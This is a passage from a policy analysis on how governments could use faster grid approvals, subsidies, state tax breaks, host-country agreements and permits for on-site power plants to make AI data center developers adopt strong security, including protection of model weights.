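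Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments that can speed up approvals have considerable freedom in what they ask for in return. Australia has promised regulatory priority to data centers that serve its national interests, for instance by funding renewable energy and sharing benefits with local communities. A government could also make priority depend on protecting model weights. Britain's AI Growth Zones aim to bring grid connections forward by up to five years. At $200 million a month, the full five years would be worth $12 billion to a gigawatt campus with no other source of power.

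Subsidies have the advantage that governments have attached security conditions to them before. rebuilding.tech cites the US smart grid grants of 2009 and the CHIPS Act, which funds semiconductor factories, as precedents. But subsidies cost far more public money. In the Carnegie model, a government would have to pay $3.5 billion per gigawatt to match the value of a six-month head start.

Faster approval also requires staff to process applications, and other customers may have to wait longer for a grid connection. The strongest objection is that officials may promise a faster opening than they can deliver, because the region has no spare power or a rushed review provokes a lawsuit. In a RAND workshop, 14 people from government and industry worked through a scenario in which local opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes at a federally approved site grew into overlapping legal, political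 and security crises. A developer that has seen this happen elsewhere will have less trust in the government's opening date.

### Common terms with host countries and states

An agreement among host countries could be useful without including every country. In the Carnegie model, the United States is the second most valuable location of the ten studied, behind the UAE. If US projects took a year longer, the United States would also fall behind Finland, India and Canada. A year's delay costs about $5.4 billion per gigawatt, slightly more than the low estimate of SL5's cost. So if only the United States required SL5, developers would most likely go to those four countries, and Washington should approach them first. Germany is less urgent because moving a project there from the United States would add about 18 months.

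The United States already has a possible forum in Pax Silica, the Trump administration's effort to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies fast-track each other's infrastructure investments, share safety research and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. Fast-track treatment could also depend on adopting the common security terms, so that a country that dropped the terms would lose it.

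US states compete in the same way. According to the Carnegie paper, developers have built quickly in the United States because they can pick friendly states and avoid obstacles in others. Typical state tax breaks are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt data center, or about $3.4 billion for a gigawatt. If the main data center states gave these tax breaks only to data centers with strong security, they would be offering developers a larger incentive than most federal land does.

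Such agreements would take years to negotiate, and some projects would go elsewhere in the meantime. The agreements would also be hard to maintain while members compete for data centers. India offers data center operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. A government willing to give up that much revenue to attract data centers might not want to risk losing them over security terms.

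### Permits for self-powered sites

The air and pipeline permits that self-powered sites need can delay a lot of computing power. Cleanview describes a 400-megawatt gas plant in New Jersey that the cloud company Nebius needed for a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. Nebius was to deliver the computing power in nine stages, seven of which depended on the plant starting in 2026, but it was struggling to get an air permit. If the stages were worth the same, about $13.5 billion of the contract depended on that permit.

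A legislature could make permits for large on-site power plants that serve AI data centers conditional on proof that the plant's main customer meets a security standard. The condition would apply on private land, whichever engine the developer bought. Developers usually need the permit while a site is still under construction, when adding security costs less. For an ordinary campus, the check could run alongside the air review without causing delay.

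But every state with suitable land and gas would have to adopt the rule, or developers would build in one that hadn't. The rule would also do little if developers could run turbines for a year before anyone enforced the permit requirement, as xAI allegedly did in Southaven. Some developers would switch to fuel cells or other equipment that is easier to get permits for.

Opponents would also have a strong argument that pollution permits exist to protect public health. If officials can delay a permit over AI security, a later government could use the same power to punish a company for its politics. A separate license for very large data centers would make its real purpose clearer, but it would be a legal requirement instead of an inducement.

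### Do strict conditions speed up the alternatives?

A developer that expects obligations on every new campus has a reason to invest in avoiding them. If it plans five campuses and each would come with $1 billion of obligations, it could spend up to $5 billion on an alternative and still break even. It might finance an engine factory or secure sites abroad. Other developers could then use the same suppliers, so a strict condition could reduce the premium the whole industry pays for alternatives.

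The usual reply is that alternatives take years and a lot of money. China, the best example, has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, with a further package of up to $47.5 billion announced in 2024. Even so, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 it made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States. This shows how hard it is to replace the leading chip suppliers, even for a government with money and strong motives. It doesn't show how much the export controls added to the difficulty, because much of the spending came before them.

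The reply is weaker for power. When large turbines sold out, data center developers found new equipment makers within about a year, and engines can arrive in 15 to 24 months. A foreign campus takes longer, but one started in the UAE might be running in under two years. A premium that depends on faster power could therefore shrink within about two years as supply expands.

Two years might still be long enough for some obligations to have lasting results. A developer that has built a shielded facility has little reason to remove the shielding when engines become plentiful. It could stop outside testing much more easily, unless its contract required the testing to continue. A government that expects a short lead should therefore ask for secure construction first and write any testing duties into agreements that outlast the shortage.
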